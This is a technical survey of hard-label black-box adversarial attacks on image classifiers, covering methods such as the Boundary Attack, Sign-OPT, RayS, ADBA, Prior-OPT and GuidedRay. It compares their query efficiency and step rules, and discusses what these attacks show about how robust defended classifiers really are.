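# Hard-label black-box attacks on image classifiers: query efficiency, geometric step rules and low-frequency search spaces

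## Attacking a classifier that returns only a label

A hard-label attack, or decision-based attack, finds a small change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it, using only the labels the classifier returns for the images the attacker submits. Researchers use these attacks to measure robustness, meaning how large a change a classifier withstands before its label changes. Each submitted image counts as one query. The Boundary Attack of 2017 was the first hard-label attack that worked on large neural networks and natural photographs, but it needed more than a million queries per image when run to the end. Much of the research since then has tried to reduce that number. Most of the reduction comes from searching along rays that start at the image, choosing each step by a geometric rule, and confining the search to changes that vary slowly across the image.

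### What the attacker sees

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, computes a score for each possible class, and returns the class with the highest score as the label. An adversarial example is an image that looks to a person like one the classifier gets right, but that receives a wrong label. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows a photograph of a bagel that a neural network labels a piano after a perturbation too faint to notice. An untargeted attack on the bagel succeeds if the network returns any label other than "bagel". A targeted attack must produce a specific class chosen beforehand, such as "piano", which is harder and usually takes more queries.

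The source image is the correctly classified image that the attacker starts from and tries to stay close to. An adversarial point is any image to which the classifier assigns a label the attacker wants, however far it is from the source image.

Attacks differ in how much of the classifier the attacker can see. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's structure and weights and can compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image alters the scores fastest. In the score-based setting, the attacker submits images and reads the scores. In the hard-label setting, the attacker reads only the winning class. Transfer attacks build adversarial examples on a surrogate model, a classifier the attacker owns, in the hope that the same images will fool the target. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, put transfer attacks in their own category, while Li and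 colleagues group them with decision-based attacks. The choice matters when comparing query counts, because a surrogate provides information that did not come from the queries. Similarly, *RLGPA* (2026), a hard-label method, does not treat score-based attacks as matched baselines, because a list of scores holds more information than one label.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. They argue for studying this most restricted setting because deployed systems rarely expose scores and because some defences hide the gradient without making the classifier any harder to fool. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but only because the network's outputs saturated and its gradients vanished. The Boundary Attack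 uses no gradient, and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it found perturbations on the distilled network almost as small as on the ordinary one (a mean squared error of 0.0042 against 0.0036). On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the error was more than twice as large on the distilled network, which makes the distance about one and a half times as large. Distillation may have added a little robustness there, but far less than the 0.5% success rate had suggested.

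### The problem and its units

Write x for the source image, y for its correct label, c(·) for the label the classifier returns, and δ for the perturbation, the list of changes to the pixel values. The attacker wants to

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to c(x + δ) ≠ y

in the untargeted case. In the targeted case the condition becomes c(x + δ) = t, where t is the chosen class. Every pixel value of x + δ must also stay within the valid range, taken here as 0 to 1.

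No attack is guaranteed to find the true minimum perturbation, so papers report how close it came within a query budget, the largest number of queries allowed per image. Some give the median perturbation size over a set of test images. Others give the attack success rate, the share of test images for which the perturbation falls below a chosen threshold within the budget. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) relate this rate to robustness through accuracy under attack, which equals the original accuracy times one minus the success rate. If a classifier is right on 80% of images and an attack succeeds on half of those, its accuracy under attack is 40%. This figure is an upper bound on its robustness, because a better attack or a larger budget could lower it.

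The size ‖δ‖ depends on the choice of norm. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. An l2 distance means little without the image size, so many papers divide it by the square root of the number of pixel values, which gives the root mean squared error, or RMSE. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for classifiers trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388. *Triangle Attack* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) counts an attack as successful at an RMSE of 0.1, 0.05 or 0.01, which for an image of this size correspond to l2 distances of about 38.8, 19.4 and 3.9.

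| RMSE | l2 distance at 224×224×3 | Typical change on a 0–255 pixel scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| 0.05 | 19.4 | 12.8 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

The two norms allow very different changes to an image. An l2 distance of 19.4 permits a shift of 0.05 in every one of the 150,528 values, but it also permits a change across the full range in about 376 of them if the rest stay the same. The meaning of an l2 threshold also depends on image size. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) sets its success threshold at an l2 distance of 25.89. This is no looser than 19.4, because its images measure 299 by 299 pixels, and at that size 25.89 is also an RMSE of 0.05.

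### Why one label carries so little information

When a classifier returns scores, an attacker can estimate the slope of a score by moving one pixel value up and down by a small amount h and dividing the difference between the two scores by 2h. The same calculation on labels gives zero almost everywhere, because such a small change rarely alters the label. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, describe the attacker's objective in this setting as a step function. It is flat on either side of the decision boundary, the surface in image space on which the label changes, and it jumps at the boundary. On the flat parts, the attacker gets no information about the direction or distance of the boundary. Hard-label attacks therefore have to concentrate on the narrow region near it, as Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving the Convergence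 Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*.

Each query therefore reveals only whether a point lies on the adversarial side of the boundary, which is at most one bit. The most useful fact about a stretch of boundary is its normal direction, the direction perpendicular to it, because that is the shortest way across. For a 224×224 colour image, the normal direction has 150,528 coordinates. If these were independent, learning just their signs would take 150,528 queries.

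### Binary search to the boundary

Using only labels, an attack can find a point where a given line crosses the classifier's decision boundary in few queries, by binary search. Let x be the source image and x′ an adversarial point. The point (1 − α)x + αx′ moves from x to x′ as α goes from 0 to 1. The attack queries the midpoint, α = 1/2. If the midpoint is adversarial, it replaces x′ as the far end of the interval, and if not, it replaces x as the near end. Either way, the interval halves and still contains a boundary crossing. The attack repeats this until the interval is short enough, then keeps the far end, which is always adversarial.

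Binary search finds the crossing to within a fraction τ of the starting distance in log₂(1/τ) queries, rounded up. One part in a thousand takes 10 queries and one part in a million takes 20. HopSkipJumpAttack needs points very close to the boundary for its later steps, so it sets τ to d^(−3/2) for the l2 norm, where d is the number of pixel values. With d = 150,528, this is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, which takes 26 queries. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) note in *Rewriting the Budget* that if the crossing is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, no other search based on such comparisons needs fewer queries on average. The method is older than adversarial examples for neural networks. In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) trace it to work from 1997 onwards on removing digital watermarks, where the attacker had a sealed detector that reported only whether the mark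 was present.

If the line passes in and out of the adversarial region several times, binary search may not find the crossing nearest the source image. Cheng and colleagues guard against this when setting up their attack by querying evenly spaced points outward from the source until the label changes, then running binary search between the last two points. The spacing still has to be fine enough to catch a thin adversarial region, and each extra point requires another query.

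The larger limitation is that the search covers a single line, and the hard part is finding a better direction for it. Brendel and colleagues remark that a line search in a random direction produces adversarial points, but with perturbations orders of magnitude larger than those of gradient-based attacks.

### The Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack starts from an image that is already adversarial but far from the source image. It then uses trial and error to find directions that move it along the decision boundary and gradually closer to the source.

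1. **Start.** In the untargeted case the attack fills an image with uniform random noise, and draws again if the classifier happens to return the correct label. In the targeted case it starts from any image that the classifier assigns to the target class.
2. **Random step.** It draws Gaussian noise for every pixel value, scales the noise to a set fraction of the current distance from the source image, and projects the result onto the sphere around the source that passes through the current point. The new point is as far from the source as the old one, only in a slightly different direction.
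3. **Step toward the source.** It moves the new point a small fraction ε of the distance toward the source image.
4. **Accept or reject.** It queries the result. If the point is still adversarial, the attack continues from there. If not, it throws the proposal away and tries again from the old point.

The attack tunes both step lengths as it runs. It periodically queries the point reached by the random step alone. Close to a boundary that is nearly flat at the scale of the step, about half of these points should be adversarial. If the share is much lower, the step is long enough for the boundary's curvature to matter, so the attack shortens the step. If the share is around 50% or higher, the attack lengthens it. A similar rule adjusts ε. As the point nears the source, ε has to shrink for any proposal to remain adversarial, and the attack has converged when ε approaches zero.

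The Boundary Attack's final perturbations were about as small as those of attacks with full access to the model. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, it reached a median mean squared error of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, between the gradient-based attacks DeepFool (0.75 × 10⁻⁷) and Carlini & Wagner (2.2 × 10⁻⁷). It needed 1.2 million queries per image, averaged over 20 images, while DeepFool needed about 7 evaluations of the network and 37 gradient computations.

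Other papers give much lower counts for the same attack. Salmani and colleagues write of "over 100,000 queries", Brunner and colleagues of hundreds of thousands. Most of the disagreement is about where to stop, as the untargeted results on ResNet-50 show. (The conversions between l2 and RMSE assume 224×224×3 images.)

| Queries per image | l2 distance | RMSE | Statistic | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
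| 1,000 | 36.9 | 0.095 | median | Chen and colleagues |
| 5,000 | 32.0 | 0.082 | median | Chen and colleagues |
| 20,000 | 2.7 | 0.007 | median | Chen and colleagues |
| 123,407 | 6.0 | 0.015 | mean | Cheng and colleagues |
| 260,797 | 3.8 | 0.010 | mean | Cheng and colleagues |
| about 1,200,000 | 0.12 | 0.0003 | median | Brendel and colleagues |

The rows do not form one curve. The distance is larger at 123,407 queries than at 20,000, probably in part because a few difficult images can raise a mean while barely affecting a median. The test images and settings also differed. The million-query figure is for a perturbation about thirty times smaller than the strictest of the usual thresholds, and Brendel and colleagues stressed that reaching a perturbation people cannot see takes far fewer queries than convergence. Targeted attacks need more queries. Chen and colleagues measured a median distance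 of 40.9 after 20,000 queries, and in tests by Brunner and colleagues on a different ImageNet classifier, only 33% of targeted attacks had reached an RMSE of 0.05 after 15,000.

Many of the attack's queries test proposals that it then rejects. Its tuning rule aims for a sideways step that fails about half the time, and the step toward the source can fail after that. The accepted proposals achieve little because a random direction in 150,528 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any useful direction. The cosine of the angle between them is typically around 0.002, so nearly all of each sideways step does not help. Progress also slows as ε falls. Shrinking the distance a hundredfold takes about 460 successful steps at ε = 1% and about 4,600 at ε = 0.1%.

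Rejected proposals also provide information that the Boundary Attack doesn't use when it draws its next proposal. A rejection shows that a certain direction leads out of the adversarial region, which suggests that the opposite direction leads further in. Chen and colleagues identified this as a source of inefficiency and built HopSkipJumpAttack to use the discarded information. Brunner and colleagues criticise the attack's noise because it changes each pixel independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar colours. The attack therefore uses its queries on patterns that are unlikely to work.

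### Find a starting point, then shrink the perturbation

Later attacks replaced nearly every part of the Boundary Attack but kept its outline, which *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides into two stages. The first finds some adversarial point, from random noise or another image, and runs a binary search back toward the source image to land near the boundary. The second repeatedly improves the direction and reduces the perturbation until the perturbation is small enough or the queries run out. Attacks differ mainly in the second stage's step rule, which picks the next adversarial point from the current one. Wang and colleagues dispute the common practice of returning to the boundary after every step, arguing that it uses more queries than it saves.

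Liu and colleagues complain that the field has neglected the first stage, finding a starting point. The neglect is understandable for untargeted l2 attacks, where noise followed by a couple of dozen halvings uses few queries out of a budget of thousands. Targeted l2 attacks also need almost no queries to start, because a straight line from the source to a photograph of the target class ends in that class. Many l-infinity attacks, however, move every pixel value by the same amount, up or down. Keeping only the signs of the difference between the two images turns the line away from the photograph, and it may miss the target class. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, found that on ImageNet, directions built this way from a photograph of the target class reached that class 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for directions built from a photograph of another class. For such attacks,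 finding a starting point can use up a good part of the query budget before the attack begins to shrink the perturbation.

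## Searching along rays from the image

One family of attacks searches over directions from the source image. For a given direction θ, the attack uses binary search to find the distance at which a ray from the image enters the adversarial region. It looks for the direction with the shortest such distance.

### Turning labels into a distance

Cheng and colleagues introduced this formulation in 2018 with an attack called OPT. For a source image x with correct label y, they define the ray distance as

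g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which c(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y.

In a targeted attack the condition becomes c(x + λθ/‖θ‖) = t. Dividing by ‖θ‖ makes the ray distance g(θ) depend only on the direction of θ, so θ and 2θ have the same ray distance. The attacker minimises g(θ) over all directions. This is equivalent to searching for the smallest adversarial perturbation directly, because every perturbation lies on some ray and the best direction leads to the closest adversarial point.

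The advantage is that g is usually continuous. Suppose an image consisted of only two pixel values, and the decision boundary were a straight line 3 units above the source image. A ray at 60° from the vertical meets the line at a distance of 3/cos 60° = 6, a ray at 50° meets it at 4.7, and a vertical ray meets it at 3. The distance falls smoothly as the ray turns toward the vertical, so an attacker who can measure it can follow the slope down to the minimum.

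The ray distance can still jump. If a ray just grazes a bulge in the adversarial region, a slight turn makes it miss the bulge and reach a more distant boundary. Cheng and colleagues therefore claim only that g is usually continuous, and plot two-dimensional examples in which it is. One example uses gradient-boosted decision trees, whose output changes in steps and has no gradient to follow, even for an attacker with full access. They also ran OPT against such trees trained on the MNIST digits, and the mean l2 distance was 0.61 after about 5,100 queries and 0.55 after about 32,000.

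### What OPT pays for a gradient

No query returns g(θ) directly. After a full outward search for its starting direction, OPT mostly needs distances for directions close to one it has already measured, so it starts from the old distance v. It lengthens v by 1% at a time if the point there still has the correct label, or shortens it in the same way if the point is adversarial, until the label changes. When the boundary has moved by less than 1%, two queries bracket it, and ten halvings then narrow the bracket to about a hundred-thousandth of v. Measuring one ray distance therefore takes 12 queries, or more if the boundary has moved further.

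OPT needs that precision because it estimates a slope by subtracting two nearly equal distances. It draws a random Gaussian vector u, turns the direction slightly toward it, and computes

[g(θ + εu) − g(θ)] / ε · u,

where ε is a small number, set to 0.005 in the experiments. If turning toward u lengthens the ray, the bracket is positive, and subtracting the result from θ turns the ray the other way. Dividing by 0.005 multiplies any error in the two distances by 200. A single random vector also gives a very noisy estimate in a space with many dimensions, so OPT averages the result over 20 of them. It then moves θ against the average and chooses the step length by a line search, which tries several lengths and uses more queries.

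OPT improved only modestly on the Boundary Attack for large images. Against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it reached a mean l2 distance of 4.71 after 127,086 queries, compared with 5.98 for the Boundary Attack after about as many. The saving was larger on MNIST, where Cheng and colleagues reported that OPT needed three to four times fewer queries. OPT did no better in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, reaching 0.237 after roughly 141,000 queries, compared with 0.221 for the Boundary Attack. A continuous objective helps, but the queries OPT needs to evaluate it offset much of the benefit.

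### Sign-OPT: one query per direction

Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, cut most of that cost. Their attack doesn't measure how much g changes when the ray turns toward u. It only finds out whether g rises or falls, and one query is enough for that. The attack already knows g(θ), so it queries the point at exactly that distance along the new ray:

x + g(θ) · (θ + εu)/‖θ + εu‖.

If this point is adversarial, the new ray has reached the adversarial region within the old distance, so turning toward u shortens the ray, and the attack records −1. If the point still has the correct label, the boundary lies further out and the attack records +1. (The exception is a ray that has already passed through a thin adversarial region and come out again.)

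In the two-value example, the ray at 60° has a ray distance of 6. On the 50° ray, the point at distance 6 is 3.9 units up, which is past the boundary, so that ray's distance is less than 6. On the 70° ray, the point at distance 6 is only 2.1 units up, short of the boundary, so that ray's distance is greater than 6.

Sign-OPT multiplies each random vector by its sign, averages the results and moves θ against the average. The table compares the number of queries Sign-OPT and OPT use for 100 directions, assuming each ray distance takes 12 queries to measure. The counts exclude the line search, which both attacks need.

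| Queries spent on one step with 100 directions | OPT | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the 100 directions | 100 × 12 = 1,200 | 100 × 1 = 100 |
| Measuring g at the new θ | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 1,212 | 112 |

In practice, the two attacks use a similar number of queries per step, but Sign-OPT tests more directions. OPT uses about 240 queries to test 20 directions, while Sign-OPT usually tests 200 directions with 200 queries.

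The signs discard the size of each slope, so a direction that greatly shortens the ray counts as much as one that barely shortens it. This matters less than one might expect for random directions. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives an accuracy formula which implies that 200 signs give about the same accuracy as 128 exact slopes. The attack still needs one precise search per step, because if it overestimates g(θ) by more than the small turns change it, every test point falls on the adversarial side and all the signs come out as −1.

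On ResNet-50, Sign-OPT reached an l2 distance of 2.99 after 30,000 queries, compared with 16.77 for OPT and 17.40 for the Boundary Attack. After 160,000 queries the three stood at 1.21, 4.27 and 4.62. Cheng and colleagues put the overall saving at five to ten times. (Their table calls these distances averages, but the success rates beside them suggest medians. At 30,000 queries, for instance, exactly half the images were within 3.0.)

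The early part of this comparison may be unreliable. The table lists the Boundary Attack's distance after 4,000 queries as 209.6. With pixel values between 0 and 1, no image of this size can be further than 194 from a uniform mid-grey, so either the pixel scale was different or the attack had made little progress. HopSkipJumpAttack is a better baseline for Sign-OPT because it also builds its steps from signs. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two were about equally query-efficient. HopSkipJumpAttack was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT sometimes ended with a smaller perturbation.

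Sign-OPT has a convergence proof, but its guarantee is weak for photographs. The proof bounds the expected slope of g after T steps by a multiple of √d/√T + d/√Q, where d is the number of pixel values and Q is the number of directions tested per step. The d/√Q term does not shrink as T grows, and with 150,528 pixel values and 200 directions it is above 10,000.

### RayS: flipping blocks of signs

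Sign-OPT was designed for the l2 norm. Liu and colleagues observe that methods that try to recover a continuous gradient still perform poorly in high dimensions, particularly under the l-infinity norm. Under that norm, once one pixel value has changed by r, all the others can also change by r without increasing the norm of the perturbation, and strong white-box attacks tend to change them all by that amount.

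*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) considers only directions in which every pixel value moves by the same amount, up or down, so each direction can be written as a list of +1s and −1s. An image with d pixel values has 2^d such directions, far too many to try, but the attack doesn't have to estimate a gradient. It changes some of the signs and checks whether the distance to the decision boundary is shorter along the new ray.

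1. **Start.** RayS begins with +1 everywhere, which brightens the whole image.
2. **Flip a block.** At stage s it divides the list into 2^s blocks of roughly equal size and reverses all the signs in one of them.
3. **Check.** It queries the new direction at the shortest distance found so far. If the label is still correct, the new ray is no improvement, and RayS discards it after this single query.
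4. **Search.** If the point is adversarial, RayS runs a binary search for the new, shorter distance and keeps the flipped block.
5. **Refine.** After trying every block, it doubles the number of blocks and starts again.

The check in step 3 is nearly the same test as Sign-OPT's single query, but RayS uses it to reject candidates, while Sign-OPT combines the answers into an estimate. RayS also has no step length to tune. With enough queries, it ends at a direction that no single sign flip can improve, though a better direction may exist.

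Flipping values in blocks helps because neighbouring pixel values often need to move the same way. Chen and Gu took the idea from earlier work on score-based attacks, which had found that the gradient is similar across nearby pixels. Using blocks also keeps the search coarse. Stages 0 to 8 contain 511 blocks in total, so on a 224×224 colour image, an attack that succeeds within about 570 queries never flips a block smaller than 294 values.

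Chen and Gu allowed 10,000 queries and changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value, or about 13 steps on the 0–255 scale. On ResNet-50, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using a mean of 574 queries. Sign-OPT succeeded on 36.0% and HopSkipJumpAttack on 19.9%. Part of this gap comes from the choice of norm, as Chen and Gu acknowledge for Sign-OPT.

RayS also exposed defences that, like defensive distillation, had looked stronger than they were under gradient-based attacks. Researchers commonly test defended classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack that follows the gradient of a loss function. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with feature scattering kept 72.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack but only 44.5% under RayS with up to 40,000 queries per image. PGD was slightly more effective on a network with ordinary adversarial training, which trains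 on adversarial examples. Accuracy there was 51.1% under PGD and 54.0% under RayS. Chen and Gu's explanation is that a loss function can be a poor guide to how close an image is to being misclassified, whereas RayS compares distances to the decision boundary directly.

### ADBA: comparing directions without measuring them

RayS still runs a binary search each time a flip passes its check. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) argue in *ADBA* that most of this precision is unnecessary, especially early on, when even the best direction found is far from good enough. To choose between two directions, the attack only has to know which has the shorter ray.

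ADBA flips two neighbouring blocks separately to get two candidate directions, and queries both at the current best radius. If both points keep the correct label, it drops both candidates. If only one point is adversarial, it chooses that direction. If both are adversarial, it tries a smaller radius, then raises or lowers it as needed until exactly one point is adversarial. It keeps the chosen direction and the radius that separated the two candidates, without finding the exact distance to the decision boundary in that direction.

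Suppose the two ray distances are independent and follow the same distribution. If the test radius is the median of that distribution, each candidate has an even chance of being adversarial there, so the test separates the two with probability 1/2. A comparison then takes two tests on average, or four queries at two queries per test. A binary search to an accuracy of 0.001 takes about ten queries. Plain ADBA tests at the midpoint of the remaining interval, while a variant, ADBA-md, tests at the median of a distribution fitted beforehand to measured ray distances. On six ImageNet classifiers, ADBA-md needed 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison, compared with 4.3 to 4.8 for plain ADBA. Its radii were cruder, so it needed somewhat more comparisons, but it still used fewer queries in total.

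The table gives the ResNet-50 results from both papers, with a limit of 0.05 per pixel value and a budget of 10,000 queries. The query counts are means over successful attacks only.

| Attack | Success, Chen and Gu | Mean queries | Success, Wang and colleagues | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 14.2% | 1,345 | 9.2% | 2,097 |
| Sign-OPT | 36.0% | 3,104 | 22.5% | 3,042 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 19.9% | 750 | 12.7% | 1,220 |
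| RayS | 99.8% | 574 | 98.8% | 1,244 |
| ADBA | – | – | 97.9% | 769 |
| ADBA-md | – | – | 99.3% | 686 |

OPT's query count is lower than Sign-OPT's only because OPT succeeds on so few images, and those are the easiest ones. RayS needed more than twice as many queries in the later tests as in the original ones. The difference in target models may explain some of this, since Wang and colleagues used the newest available weights for ResNet-50 and Chen and Gu used a version with 76.2% accuracy. In the later tests, ADBA-md needed 45% fewer queries than RayS on ResNet-50, and between 35% and 58% fewer across the six classifiers, although its ResNet-50 count was still higher than the original RayS figure.

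### ARS-OPT: looking ahead

For the l2 norm, later work built on Sign-OPT and tried to make more progress with each step. Xu and colleagues published ARS-OPT in December 2025. It adapts Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a standard optimisation technique that builds momentum over successive steps and measures the slope slightly ahead of the current position.

ARS-OPT keeps two vectors, the current direction θ and a momentum vector m that accumulates past steps. It first mixes them into a lookahead direction

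θ̃ = (1 − α)θ + αm,

where α is between 0 and 1. At θ̃ it tests q random directions, all perpendicular to one another, with Sign-OPT's one-query test, and combines the signs into a single vector v. It then measures how steeply g changes along v, using exact ray distances. This produces two estimates of the gradient:

G₁ = [g(θ̃ + εv) − g(θ̃)] / ε · v

G₂ = d / ((2/π)(q − 1) + 1) · G₁.

G₁ is on average too short, because v captures only a small part of the true gradient. G₂ corrects the length, by a factor of about 1,179 for 150,528 pixel values and 200 directions. G₂ is therefore right on average over many random draws, although any single G₂ is mostly noise. ARS-OPT uses G₁ to step from θ̃ to the next θ, and G₂, scaled down by a small coefficient, to update m. The convergence proof depends on G₂ being right on average.

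Xu and colleagues prove that for an idealised version of the algorithm, the gap between the current distance and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/T², where T is the number of steps. For Sign-OPT they prove a rate of (ln T)/T. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 would cut the first bound by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of less than 7.

The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex, which roughly means that it has a single bowl shape with no separate local minima. A classifier's ray distance, however, is convex only if it is the same in every direction. As a point moves from a vector θ₁ along a straight line in the direction θ₂, the point's own direction from the origin gradually turns toward θ₂. Because g depends only on direction, it approaches g(θ₂) and stays bounded along the line. A convex function that stays bounded along an endless line cannot rise along it, so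 g(θ₂) is at most g(θ₁). Swapping the two vectors gives the reverse inequality, so the distances must be equal.

The constants are unfavourable too. The bound divides T by the same factor of about 1,179, but 10,000 queries allow at most 50 steps of 200 tests each. The theorem is a reason to try momentum, but the case for ARS-OPT has to rest on experiments.

ARS-OPT's results are mixed for untargeted attacks. Against Inception-v4, a convolutional network, its mean l2 distance after 10,000 queries was 9.30, slightly worse than Sign-OPT's 8.79. It did better against a Swin Transformer, at 7.21 versus Sign-OPT's 9.90. (Transformers process an image as a set of patches, while convolutional networks slide small filters across it.) In targeted attacks ARS-OPT was clearly better on both, with distances after 20,000 queries of 12.69 on Inception-v4 and 6.96 on Swin, compared with 16.28 and 19.95 for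 Sign-OPT. Xu and colleagues attribute the targeted results to the lookahead direction, which they say lowers the risk of getting stuck in a local minimum. A version of ARS-OPT that draws its random directions from a smaller space did even better.

### Borrowing directions from a surrogate

Random directions are poor guesses, and an attacker with a surrogate model can make better ones. Ma and colleagues built two attacks that do this, Prior-Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT. Both use a prior, which is a direction the attacker has reason to favour before making any query. Here it is the gradient of the ray distance measured on the surrogate.

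That gradient cannot be computed directly, because even on the surrogate the ray distance comes from a binary search, which is not differentiable. Ma and colleagues use the surrogate's scores instead. Let h(θ, λ) be the surrogate's score for the correct class minus its highest other score at distance λ along θ. On the surrogate's boundary, h is zero. If turning the ray slightly at fixed λ makes h positive, the point is back inside the correct class and the boundary is farther along the new ray. The gradient of h with respect to θ, with λ held at the boundary distance, therefore points in the same direction as the gradient of the ray distance. These calculations use only the surrogate, so they require no queries to the target model.

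The attack places the surrogate's gradient first in a list of random vectors and makes the vectors orthogonal without changing the direction of this prior. Prior-Sign-OPT then tests the sign of each vector with one query. This undervalues a good prior by giving it the same weight as each random vector. With 200 vectors, the estimate's cosine similarity with the true gradient would be only 0.07 even if the prior were perfect.

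Prior-OPT weights the prior by its usefulness. It combines the random vectors into one by their signs, as Sign-OPT does, and then measures the exact slope along both the prior and this combined vector. This adds a few binary searches per step. If the prior is useless on the attacked classifier, its measured slope is near zero and it contributes almost nothing to the estimate. The formulas of Ma and colleagues imply that a prior whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.1 raises the typical cosine of the whole estimate from about 0.03 to 0.10 on a 224×224 colour image. A prior helps if its cosine exceeds about 0.002, which is no higher than that of an average random direction.

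Surrogates differ more in the experiments than this weak requirement suggests. The table gives mean l2 distances in untargeted attacks after 2,000 and 10,000 queries.

| Attacked classifier | Sign-OPT, no surrogate | Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 | Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 and a second surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 21.2 → 4.8 | 7.1 → 2.2 | 6.5 → 2.0 |
| GC ViT | 35.8 → 7.2 | 29.1 → 5.9 | 16.2 → 3.7 |
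| Swin Transformer | 53.4 → 9.9 | 39.4 → 9.6 | 18.0 → 4.9 |
| ViT | 25.3 → 4.6 | 22.7 → 5.2 | 11.3 → 3.6 |

The surrogate ResNet-50 shares a convolutional design with the target ResNet-101, and it cuts the distance after 2,000 queries to a third. The other three targets are transformers, and ResNet-50 helps much less with them. On ViT, Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 is ahead of plain Sign-OPT at 2,000 queries but behind it at 5,000. The formulas don't rule this out, since they describe the accuracy of a single step, not the result of many. Adding ConViT, another transformer, as a second surrogate restores a clear lead on all three. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture therefore does better with surrogates of different kinds than with a single one.

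Targeted attacks benefit less from a surrogate. Against Inception-v4, Prior-OPT with one surrogate had a smaller mean distance than Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries, but a larger one after 20,000 (19.8 versus 16.3). One likely reason is that a ray that reaches the target class on the attacked classifier may never reach it on the surrogate. The attack must then choose a different target class for the surrogate, so the resulting gradient is for a different boundary.

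PARS-OPT, also from Xu and colleagues, adds surrogate gradients to ARS-OPT. With ResNet-50 as its only surrogate, it reached 5.01 on Swin after 10,000 untargeted queries, compared with 9.62 for Prior-OPT and 7.21 for ARS-OPT without a surrogate. Momentum seems to make up for some of the mismatch between architectures. The largest test was against CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. Within 10,000 queries, PARS-OPT with two surrogates brought 78.8% of images below an RMSE of about 0.03, compared with 73.4% for Prior-OPT, 30.7% for ARS-OPT and 19.4% for Sign-OPT. Surrogates again added little to long targeted attacks. On Swin after 20,000 queries, ARS-OPT reached 6.96 without a surrogate and PARS-OPT reached 6.90 with two.

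### GuidedRay: finding a first direction for a targeted attack

All these step rules need a direction that reaches the adversarial region. In targeted l-infinity attacks, sign directions often fail to reach it. Yuan and colleagues checked 200 distances along each ray for 5,000 ImageNet source images and found success rates of 10.1% for target-class photographs and 0.5% for others. The problem is milder with fewer classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten, the rates were 38.7% and 21.5%.

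GuidedRay, which Yuan and colleagues published in September 2026, deals with this by trying many varied directions with one query each. It takes a photograph of the target class and alters it at random, by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or shifting its colours. The signs of the difference between the altered photograph and the source image give a candidate direction. GuidedRay queries the point on that ray at the same l2 distance from the source as the altered photograph. If the classifier returns the target class, GuidedRay accepts the direction and shortens the ray with RayS's block flipping. Otherwise, it discards the direction, even though the ray might have reached the target class at another distance.

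Variety matters because similar directions tend to fail together. In a test on CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues sorted altered photographs by how many signs they changed from the original. In 73% of trials, a set of 200 similar directions contained at least one that worked, compared with 98% for sets of 200 varied directions.

The table shows success rates for targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier, DenseNet-121. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.2, or 51 steps on the 0–255 scale, which is four times the limit Chen and Gu set for untargeted attacks.

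| Queries | GuidedRay, 1 photograph | GuidedRay, 30 photographs | HopSkipJumpAttack | Sign-OPT | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 17.1% | 36.2% | 15.0% | 1.4% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 24.6% | 50.9% | 18.3% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 35.6% | 71.3% | 25.5% | 3.7% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 40.2% | 77.4% | 35.5% | 6.1% | 0% |

RayS fails completely because it starts from an evenly brightened image and has no information about the target class. With one photograph, GuidedRay's lead over HopSkipJumpAttack is fairly small at 500 and 5,000 queries and larger in between. More photographs help GuidedRay a great deal, but the other attacks had only one, so that comparison is unequal.

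Finding a first direction remains the limiting step. With one photograph and up to 10,000 queries, GuidedRay found a working direction for only 42.0% of the ImageNet images, barely more than the 40.2% on which the whole attack succeeded within 5,000 queries. The search used an average of 6,264 queries over all images. Since the failed searches used all 10,000, the successful ones must have averaged about 1,100.

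Yuan and colleagues report that 47.2% of unaltered target-class photographs on ImageNet pass the one-query test, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. A test at one distance should not succeed more often than a scan of 200 distances, which succeeded 10.1% of the time, and a pass rate near one half would make the long searches unnecessary. The lower rate fits the other results better.

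The choice of starting direction hardly matters in untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as a success. On the same ImageNet classifier, with a perturbation limit of 0.03 and 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 93.9% of images and RayS on 93.4%.

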